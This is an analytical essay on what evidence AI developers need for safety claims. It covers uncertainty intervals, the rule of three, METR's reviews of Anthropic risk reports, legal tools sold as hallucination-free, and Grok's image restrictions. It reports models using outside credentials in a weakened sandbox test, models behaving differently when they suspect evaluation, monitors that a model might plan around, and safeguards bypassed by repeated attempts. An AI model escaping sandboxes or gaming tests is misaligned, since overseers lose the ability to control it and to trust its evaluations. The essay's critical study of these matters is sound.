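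Press releases with explicit caveats may even get more coverage. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by their actual content, 66% of those with a sentence about causes made the news, against 52% of those without. Sumner and colleagues had found a similar gap for caveats about causes, 69% against 51%, in a small number of releases. Caveats might make a release more credible, or press officers might take more care over studies they expect to be big news. Caution seems unlikely to reduce coverage much, but a small reduction is still possible.

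### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the sandbox

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. In one safety test, the company ran the model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from everything outside. Anthropic had deliberately weakened this sandbox to see whether the model would use outside files or credentials. In the Help Net Security article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 used them in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

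In Anthropic's system card, the matching section is 6.5.1, which Mowshowitz lists as "Sandbox Escapes" in a review of the card. In a separate set of automated audits, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% doesn't come from the sandbox test, but it is a reason to be careful with the 3.1%, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

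Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens with the models' abilities, availability and price. The safety and alignment section comes after those on performance and science. The headlines therefore gave the sandbox result more prominence than the announcement did. This differs from the usual worry about press releases, which is that journalists repeat a safety claim the company promotes.

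The Help Net Security headline's phrase "less sandbox-breaking behavior" is accurate but doesn't specify the comparison. Mythos 5.2's rate was 92% lower than the 39% for Mythos 5, which came out in June. It was 6% lower than the rate for Opus 5.5, a gap of 0.2 percentage points that could well be chance. Many readers would probably assume a comparison with Mythos 5.1, the version that 5.2 replaced, but the 39% is for the version before that.

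The headline also has no room to mention the weakened sandbox, so a reader can't tell from it that the test was artificial or that 3.1% doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. Someone who read the whole story would be fairly well informed, because Pogorelec does mention the sandbox there. The story also reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

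The security news site SecurityWeek published a similar headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). Web pages carry a short description that can appear below the headline when someone shares a link. One description for this article begins "Anthropic says" and refers to "a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests". The headline has neither "Anthropic says" nor "in controlled tests". Readers could even take "Fewer Sandbox Escapes" to mean that models had been escaping in real use and now do so less often.

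Wording can change even within a single page. According to the text of the Help Net Security story, Anthropic recorded "about 55% fewer blocks" with Fable 5.2 and says the model's safeguards are "as robust as" those in Fable 5.1. The page's description drops "about" and replaces "robust" with "strong". Losing "about" hardly matters, but "strong" could mean only that a safeguard blocks a lot, not that it holds up against new attacks.

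Anthropic's earlier announcement of Mythos 5 shows how a short summary can mislead even when it includes hedges. In June, Anthropic wrote that the model's level of misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", limiting the claim to one automated assessment and referring readers to the system card. But Mythos 5 also had the 39% rate in the sandbox test. Both statements can be true because they describe different tests, but a reader who remembered only "low" would not have expected the 39% rate.

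### From health news to AI news

The health findings probably apply to AI in one respect. A developer's wording should influence how journalists describe a new model, because they are short of time and depend heavily on what the developer gives them. Adams and colleagues expect their results to hold for other kinds of cautious wording, because journalists seem to respond to how confident a claim sounds rather than to the study's design. They note that nobody had yet confirmed this.

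The findings on coverage are less relevant to the biggest developers. Nearly half the health releases got no coverage, whereas a major new model from OpenAI or Anthropic will make the news however cautiously the company describes it. These companies have more reason to worry about losing customers to a competitor with bolder claims, a risk the health studies didn't examine. A small AI company looking for attention is in a position more like a university's.

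Exaggeration is also harder to define for AI. The health researchers could compare each press release with a peer-reviewed paper, though they admitted that papers contain exaggeration too. An AI developer usually writes both the system card and the launch post, so comparing them would miss any overstatement in the card.

The health researchers also looked only for claims that had become stronger. In AI news, dropping a hedge can make a model sound safer or more dangerous, depending on the claim. If a system card warns that a model "may" help an attacker and the headline leaves out "may", the developer looks worse than its evidence justifies.

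None of the three health studies measured how often "mitigate" turns into "prevent", or how often a story leaves out the baseline, the comparison or the test conditions. The Mythos 5.2 headlines mainly left out the comparison and the test conditions, but one result in two outlets can't show how common those omissions are. To find out, researchers could take every safety claim in a set of system cards and record what happens to its verb, numbers and conditions in the launch post, the news stories and their headlines. A randomised trial would be harder, because a developer normally publishes only one launch post for each model. Researchers could instead give journalists different versions of a fictional post and ask them to write the story and the headline.

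## Evidence for claims to address, mitigate or reduce a risk

Readers can check a safety claim only if they know what evidence should support it. Developers should have more evidence for stronger claims.

| Claim | Evidence a reader should expect |
|---|---|
| "We addressed the risk" | A named safeguard that is in place |
| "We reduced the risk" | A comparison with a baseline, the size of the effect and an interval |
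| "We mitigated the risk" | The pathway to harm, the part of it that the safeguard affects, and the residual risk |
| "We sufficiently mitigated the risk" or "The risk is low" | A residual risk, a threshold, and an argument that the first is below the second |

Some of these standards are stricter than the literal meanings of the words. Many readers take "addressed" to mean "fixed", so a developer who says it has addressed a risk should at least be able to name something it has done about it.

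### A safeguard that is in place

To support "address", a developer should name the safeguard and state which products and users it covers, because it may be in place for only some of them. Anthropic uses classifiers to screen conversations for help with biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that these classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The claim "we address this risk with classifiers" could then have been true for customers' conversations but not for the contractors'. A log of whether the classifiers ran on each exchange would have shown where the claim was true.

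The developer should also list deliberate gaps, such as OpenAI's decision not to apply its misalignment monitoring to Astra in one programming interface. If the developer has only started to study a problem, as OpenAI had with emotional dependence on GPT-5, "we are researching this" is more accurate than "we are addressing this".

None of this evidence shows that the safeguard works. A developer who hasn't measured the safeguard's effect should say so in the same sentence as the claim, because readers will otherwise assume there is an effect.

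### A measured reduction

If a filter cuts harmful answers from 200 to 20 in 1,000 requests, its developer has good evidence for the word "reduced". In a real test, both figures would be estimates, so each would need an uncertainty interval.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 20% | 17.6% to 22.6% |
| Residual risk | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
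| Absolute reduction | 20% − 2% | 18 percentage points | 15.7 to 20.5 points |
| Relative reduction | 18 ÷ 20 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

Another 1,000 requests of the same type would give slightly different counts. If testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson method:

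(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the residual risk, p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of requests (1,000), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The method also works for the two reductions, because the developer sent the same requests twice and the filter never caused a new harmful answer. The absolute reduction is therefore the share of all requests where the filter prevented a harmful answer (180 out of 1,000), and the relative reduction is the share of the original harmful answers that it prevented (180 out of 200).

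A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval for the residual risk, 1.1% to 2.9%, but it is unreliable when failures are few. For 2 harmful answers in 100 requests, its lower limit is below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

The interval matters because a small test leaves the remaining rate uncertain. A fall from 20 answers to 2 in 100 requests is also a 90% reduction, but the remaining rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Even a test of 1,000 requests provides little more information than a test of 100 if it uses 100 questions in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a question tend to succeed or fail together.

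The choice of baseline can make the same filter look very good or barely useful. Suppose the developer could compare its result with any of these:

| Baseline | Harmful answers before | With the new filter | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before any safety training | 950 | 20 | 98% |
| The finished model without a filter | 200 | 20 | 90% |
| The product already on sale, with an older filter | 25 | 20 | 20% |

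All three reductions are accurate. The 98% reduction reflects everything the developer did for safety, and only the 90% reduction isolates the effect of the new filter. A customer deciding whether to upgrade needs the 20% figure, but that is a difference of five answers in 1,000, which could easily be chance. Whoever writes the launch post will be tempted to use the 98% figure. "The filter reduced harmful answers" should refer to a comparison with the same model, given the same requests, without the filter.

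Developers can also overestimate a mitigation's effect by accident. If a model answers any harmful request 20% of the time, at random, a tester who sends 1,000 requests will get about 200 harmful answers. If the tester then makes a change that does nothing and resends only those 200 requests, about 40 will get harmful answers again, so failures will appear to have fallen by 80%. The tester can avoid this error by also rerunning the unchanged model on those 200 requests, or by testing both versions on a fresh set. OpenAI's retest of dots in "selected scenarios" would have this weakness if the company picked scenarios where attacks had succeeded and didn't repeat them under the old policy.

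Comparisons between systems are even less reliable. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Chouldechova and others, which found that differences in attack success rates often come from how testers measured success rather than from how good the attacks were.

### The pathway to harm

A developer who says a safeguard "mitigates" a risk is claiming that it reduces harm, and a count of harmful answers doesn't by itself measure harm. For an answer to cause harm, someone has to want it, get it, find it accurate enough to use, and act on it. A filter that blocks harmful answers affects only whether the person gets one. A developer who writes "mitigated" should set out these steps, show which one the safeguard changes, and estimate the remaining risk.

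The steps matter because people can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a chance r of getting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in k attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^k.

| Attempts | Chance of a harmful answer without the filter | With the filter | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 90% |
| 10 | 89% | 18% | 80% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 87% | 13% |

The filter blocks most people who try once but does little to stop someone who keeps trying. If the developer also suspended accounts after five attempts, an attacker with one account would succeed only about 10% of the time, though they could open more accounts. Real attempts also aren't independent, so people who learn from each refusal will succeed more often than in the table, and people who keep resending the same failed request will succeed less often.

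Anthropic's August report on its misalignment risk separates harm from the company's internal use of models from harm through customers' use, and reversible harm from irreversible harm. It also separates monitoring that reviews a model's work afterwards from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. The last distinction is important for interpreting "mitigated", because monitoring after the fact can limit reversible damage, but an alert an hour after an irreversible action doesn't help much unless the prospect of detection would have deterred the agent.

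### Thresholds and safety cases

The interval shows whether a test has met the threshold behind a phrase like "sufficiently mitigated". The whole interval lies between 1% and 5%, so the filter clearly passes a threshold of 5% and fails one of 1%. With a threshold of 3%, the estimate of 2% passes, but the interval includes rates above 3%. The developer should then run a larger test before writing "sufficiently". At the same rate, 3,000 requests would bring the upper end of the interval down to about 2.6%.

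Passing still doesn't show that the product is safe enough to release. Somebody has to argue that these requests resemble real attacks and that the threshold is right. A safety case sets out that argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and its partners. They divide a safety case into claims, which are statements that can be true or false, evidence, such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

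The claims can be absolute, marginal or based on a threshold:

| Type of claim | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "This product is acceptably safe for public use" | The evidence has to cover every serious risk |
| Marginal | "This version is no riskier than the last one" | The last one may not have been safe |
| Threshold-based | "The model answers fewer than 5% of these requests" | The threshold may be wrong, or may measure the wrong thing |

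"Reduced" is a marginal claim, "sufficiently mitigated" is threshold-based, and "the risk is low" is absolute. Developers who have evidence only for a marginal claim shouldn't make an absolute one. Lee and colleagues point out that testers often have to compare AI with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified as safe. They also warn that thresholds for AI are often incomplete, overlapping or dependent on context.

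Risk can also build up across a series of marginal claims. No test can show that one version is exactly as safe as another, so a developer has to allow some tolerance. If each version can be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth new version could be 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), even though every release met the standard.

### METR's review of Anthropic's "low" rating

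Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low". The rating had been "very low" in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In its numbered claims, Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rating: its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, they are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways Anthropic hasn't noticed, and its safeguards would probably mitigate the harm if they were.

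In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

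A reader who hears only that METR agreed the risk was "low" could reasonably conclude that METR had endorsed the safeguards. The heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is more informative, but it omits METR's reason for agreeing, which matters most for the next model.

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model is capable of causing one, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. A developer and a reviewer agree about the model's capability but disagree about the other two conditions, and both call any probability under 1% "low".

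| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable | 1% | 1% |
| A capable model would try | 10% | 50% |
| The safeguards would fail | 10% | 50% |
| Overall risk | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Overall risk if the next model has a 60% chance of being capable | 0.6% | 15% |

The developer and the reviewer both write "low" for the current model, although their estimates differ by a factor of 25. For the next model, only the developer can still write "low".

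A "low" rating that depends on limited capabilities therefore has to be justified again for each new model, and this seems to be getting harder. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had given a similar reason a year earlier, agreeing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low partly because those models weren't capable enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Automating research is a different ability from acting covertly, but any argument that a model can't do something requires tests hard enough for the model to fail.

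METR's agreement is limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

METR's reviews of another section, on AI that automates AI research, also show that a risk can be "low" without the model being "below the threshold". In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for this risk. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent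 because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but a reader who sees "low" may well assume that the models hadn't reached any threshold.

### From the test to real use

The interval of 1.3% to 3.1% accounts only for chance in picking the requests. Differences between the test and real use can matter far more. Customers write in other languages, hold long conversations and connect the model to tools the testers didn't try, and attackers change their methods once they meet the filter. Companies that build on another developer's model may also no longer be running the system they tested because, according to Lee and colleagues, the model can change without notice.

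If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the measured rate can be wrong in a way that a larger sample can't fix. Suppose the developer had used refusal training instead of a filter and got the same result, 20 harmful answers in 1,000. If the model recognised 400 of the requests as tests and refused them all, the 20 answers came from the other 600, a rate of 3.3%, which is above the top of the interval. If it recognised and refused 900, the rate for the rest is 20%, the same as the developer's starting rate. In that case, the training might have taught the model little except how to behave in tests.

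This concern applies to current models. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. In the company's audits, the share of transcripts in which suspicion of a test affected a real choice rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested wouldn't spoil a result if the model behaved the same way regardless. As cheema explains, this "evaluation invariance" is the property to look for. A developer could check for it by making some versions of a test more realistic than others and comparing failure rates, or by comparing test results with logs of real use. If the rates differ, the developer should base the residual risk in the claim on results from the conditions closest to real use.

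### Letting other people check

Vishwarupe and colleagues at the University of Oxford want NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, to require reproducible evidence for safety claims about the most capable models. They describe an "evidential inversion", in which anyone can rerun an ordinary image recognition test, but a claim that a powerful model is safe enough to release often comes with only a summary. The requirement would apply to papers that argue for a release decision, or argue that a model has crossed a threshold or that a mitigation is adequate. Papers that report benchmark scores without drawing such conclusions would be exempt.

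One of their examples is a claim that a type of training reduces toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model. To evaluate it, reviewers would need the training settings, the reward model that scored answers during training, the evaluation code and the base model, which the developer may no longer offer.

Authors would make an inventory of their safety claims, state the scope of each one, and choose a level of disclosure that reviewers could challenge:

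| Disclosure | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or ready for release |

The restricted level is the most relevant to safety verbs. Under what Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling", authors who can't show their evidence even in confidence have to weaken the claim to match. A developer applying this to a system card could still write "we added a filter", but not "we sufficiently mitigated the risk".

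When only a reviewer can see the full evidence, the public has to rely on the reviewer's judgement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can form their own views and judge the evaluators. Cotra works with METR, so this standard would apply to Cotra's own reports.

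The Oxford proposal would apply to conference papers but not to system cards or launch posts. A bad test can also give reproducible results. If a model recognises the test, many laboratories could rerun it and all get the same misleading figure. Publishing the test requests might even make the figure more misleading, because developers could train on them.

### Risks that nobody can count

A critic could accept the demand for figures when the risk is harmful answers but reject it for catastrophes. Developers cannot give a model 1,000 real chances to cause a catastrophe and count how often it does, so they cannot measure the risk before or after mitigation. Because catastrophes are expected to be very rare, the absence of one so far is weak evidence about the risk. The critic would argue that requiring figures forces developers either to invent them or to say nothing about the most important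 risks.

Cotra accepts that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught models to do well on them. Cotra also thinks that companies' claims about this are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra's answer is to produce much more evidence by treating the open questions as scientific ones and having outside investigators work on them.

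Some of that evidence can come from steps on the pathway to catastrophe that happen often enough to be counted. Testers can measure how often a model uses credentials it shouldn't have, or how often a monitor catches attacks they planted. A developer could then truthfully write that it reduced unauthorised use of credentials, and give a baseline and an uncertainty interval, without claiming to have measured the risk of catastrophe.

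Showing how well safeguards work together is harder than showing how well each one works. If three safeguards each miss one attack in 100 and fail independently, all three will miss one in a million. But if one attack in 1,000 exploits a weakness they share, such as a model's ability to tell when it is being monitored, all three will miss about one in 1,000, roughly a thousand times as many. Developers who multiply failure rates together therefore need evidence that the failures are independent, which is a strong assumption when the model can plan around the safeguards.

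A developer can state the part that remains a judgement as a range, give its reasons and describe what would change its mind. The range may be badly wrong, and a number can look more scientific than it is. But "low" is just as uncertain, and it also hides disagreements like the one above between Anthropic and METR. If both had given ranges, readers could have seen how far apart they were.

A developer that has monitoring in place but doesn't know how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe can still say so. It can then claim to have addressed the risk, but not to have reduced it.

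## Evidence for claims to prevent or eliminate a risk

Suppose the developer improves its filter and sends the model 300 new harmful requests, and the model answers none of them. This result supports the claim that the filter "eliminated" harmful answers to those 300 requests, but not to harmful requests in general. A model that answers one harmful request in every 100 would still have about a one in 20 chance of answering none of the 300.

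No number of successful tests can prove that a risk has been "eliminated", because nobody can test every possible request. More tests without a failure can only lower the highest plausible failure rate.

### The rule of three

A simple formula gives that rate. Suppose each request has the same chance p of getting a harmful answer, and the result of one request doesn't affect the others. The chance that a single request gets no harmful answer is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n requests does is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

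1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3 (ln is the natural logarithm)
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3
4. p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean trials, the bound is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number of clean trials needed for a 1% bound as 299, so the approximation is good. The Wilson formula used earlier would give 1.3% for 300 trials because it allows for error on both sides of the estimate.

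The true failure rate could be far below the 1% bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* points out that deaths can still happen after a surgeon reports a series of operations without any. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical studies, says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. In AI testing, if the software that grades the model's answers misses half of the harmful ones, 300 trials with no detected harm are compatible with a failure rate of 2%.

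Kaur objects to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and calculates the strength of the evidence from a clean result (no failures) on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A clean result is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. AdvBench can therefore help to rule out common failures but provides almost no evidence about rare ones.

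Larger benchmarks don't solve the problem for very rare failures. Kaur calculates that if the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, halving it would make 100,000 trials without a failure less than twice as likely. Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such risks.

### Repeated attempts

A failure rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. The earlier formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts:

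1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 63%

On average, 100 attempts produce one success. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is below 100% because some attackers will succeed more than once and others not at all.

The table combines this calculation with the rule of three. The last two columns assume that the true failure rate equals the rule's upper bound for a test with no failures.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts | Expected failures in a million attempts |
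|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 63% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

A developer who wants to claim that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 1% chance of success needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a product with millions of users could fail every day.

### Attempts that are not independent

These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every request gets through 1% of the time, or that one request in 100 always gets through and the others never do. In the second case, resending a refused request will never work, but trying all 100 requests is certain to.

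Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 prompts to four models, three times each. For 82% of the prompt-model pairs, all three answers were acceptable. Broadwater then sent the same prompts up to 100 times each. Many that had looked safe failed occasionally, even with the models' randomness set to zero. The models were small or fairly old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current products, but a test that sends each prompt only once could miss occasional failures in any model.

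The upper bound also rises if many of the requests are rewordings of one another. With 30 questions in ten wordings each, it could be as high as 10%, the bound for 30 trials. When the wordings are only loosely related, statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of wordings per question, and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With ten wordings and a ρ of only 0.1, 300 requests provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound is roughly 1.9%.

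Attackers are more likely to succeed if they learn from each refusal. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success, and each refusal helps them raise it by a tenth of a percentage point. Their chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then over 99%, compared with 63% for someone who learns nothing. Attackers can also publish a method that works, which may then succeed close to 100% of the time for everyone who copies it, whatever failure rate the developer measured before release.

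For this reason, Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial if the expert adjusts each attempt in light of the last. If an expert sends 300 messages this way without success, they count as one unsuccessful trial, not 300. If ten separate campaigns by different people all failed, the upper bound on the share of such campaigns that succeed would be 26%.

A failed campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if the attacker succeeds much more often against unsafe models than safe ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would therefore multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But the developer has to know how often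 the attacker succeeds against unsafe models, which means testing the attacker on a model known to have the weakness. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never publish the results.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, wrote in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse and that safeguards need continuous development. In its *Artificial Intelligence* report (November 2026), GAO found that the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all responded to its tests but did not withstand them.

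### What can support the strong verbs

"Prevented" is easiest to support when it describes a single event, such as a filter blocking a request. The developer needs a record of the block and some reason to think the model would otherwise have answered the request. Running the same request without the filter would provide that reason.

The claim "the filter prevents harmful answers" covers future requests as well as tested ones. A developer with only test results should replace it with a bound, such as "we are 95% confident that the model answers fewer than 1% of harmful requests in tests of this kind". To claim that the filter prevents all harmful answers, the developer needs a reason that doesn't depend on sampling.

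Removing an AI system's capability or access can support a claim to prevent a risk. An agent without an email account or a network connection can't send an email, even if someone tricks it into trying. An inspector can confirm this by checking what the agent is connected to, without sampling its behaviour.

A claim that a test environment prevents a model from getting out holds only if every way out is closed. In Anthropic's deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 still used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios. A developer who describes a test environment as secure, as OpenAI has, needs evidence about the isolation itself.

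Removing knowledge is harder to verify than removing a connection. A developer can delete every document it finds about a dangerous chemical from the training data, but the model might work out the missing steps from ordinary chemistry or look them up online. Withdrawing a feature from some users doesn't justify the word "eliminate" either, because the remaining users can still cause the harm.

**A proof about a bounded component** can cover every possible input, which no test of a language model can do. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a short program that rejects any payment over $100. A mathematician could prove that the program never approves a larger payment, whatever the agent sends it. The claim "The program prevents single payments over $100" would then be justified, as long as the program runs as written and the agent has no other way to pay. But the proof would not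 show that the program prevents large losses, since the agent could make 50 payments of $99.

A claim limited to stated conditions can be true even when the general claim is not. If the conditions are narrow enough, a developer can check every case. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five (2026)* measures a model's zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which the model makes no mistakes. In multiplication, two mid-sized Qwen2.5 models made no mistakes with numbers up to 20, and the largest Qwen2.5 model made none with numbers up to 40. Checking only a random sample of problems might have missed an isolated mistake below those limits.

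The conditions have to include everything that affects the result. The smallest Qwen2.5 model's horizon varied from 0 to 10 across five phrasings of the same multiplications. "The model makes no mistakes with numbers up to 10" would be true for one phrasing and false for the other four. Few safety problems are as easy to list as multiplications, so a developer will more often have to write something like "the filter stopped all 300 harmful requests in our English-language test".

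### Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

Lawyers who use AI for research risk relying on hallucinations, which are false statements or citations that look plausible. To avoid them, legal research companies turned to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content, and one of its executives said the technique "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

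In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these tools in spring 2024 on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't choose them based on the tools' answers. Some questions came from bar exams. Others concerned recent changes in the law, rested on a false premise or asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

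LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on one in three. A single hallucination is enough to disprove a claim to have eliminated them, so these results disprove any such claim about these tools, regardless of sampling error.

Even "reduced" needs care, because a tool can lower its hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that the researchers tested without access to a legal database. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to 62% of the questions. When it or Westlaw's tool did answer directly, the answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Answering fewer questions may be sensible, but it isn't what most buyers would expect from "reduces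 hallucinations".

LexisNexis's promise was narrower than it looked because it covered only linked citations. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist, it cited a real case, but another judge had written the opinion. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that it led to a real document. The researchers point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard.

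The promise is limited to one component, and it may well have been true. But lawyers need to know whether a case supports the argument, and a working link doesn't show that. Real cases that don't support the argument are also harder to catch than fake ones, because a lawyer has to read them to find the problem.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower hallucination rate and offered to work with Stanford on benchmarks, but didn't publish the data. LexisNexis, which released a new version of its tool after the test, said "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This statement made the limit of its promise much clearer than the original advertisement had.

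The companies had some grounds for complaint, but none that would support a claim to have avoided hallucinations altogether. Thomson Reuters had not made Westlaw's tool generally available to researchers, who tested it only in late May 2024, after the others. Many of the questions were also deliberately difficult, so the hallucination rates may not match those in everyday work.

These rates are now out of date. LexisNexis launched a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. Nobody appears to have published a comparable independent test of either. But there is evidence that errors still happen. In April 2026, a US federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The cases cited were real, but the court held that this did not excuse the lawyer's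 failure to check the brief. One brief can't show how often the tool makes mistakes, or whether it makes fewer than its predecessors.

### Grok and "measures to prevent"

In January 2026, xAI faced an international outcry because people were using its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photos. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, which narrowed access but did not eliminate it.

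On 14 January, the safety team at X, Musk's social network, said it had taken "technological measures to prevent" Grok's account on X from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It said the restriction also applied to subscribers.

The Washington Times (2026) noted the next day that, according to multiple reports, people could still use Grok in this way despite the measures. TechSpot mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. Neither outlet gave the number of attempts or successes, so the measures may have stopped most requests or very few. The early failures could have come from a slow rollout, which xAI could fix by finishing it, or from a weakness in the measures.

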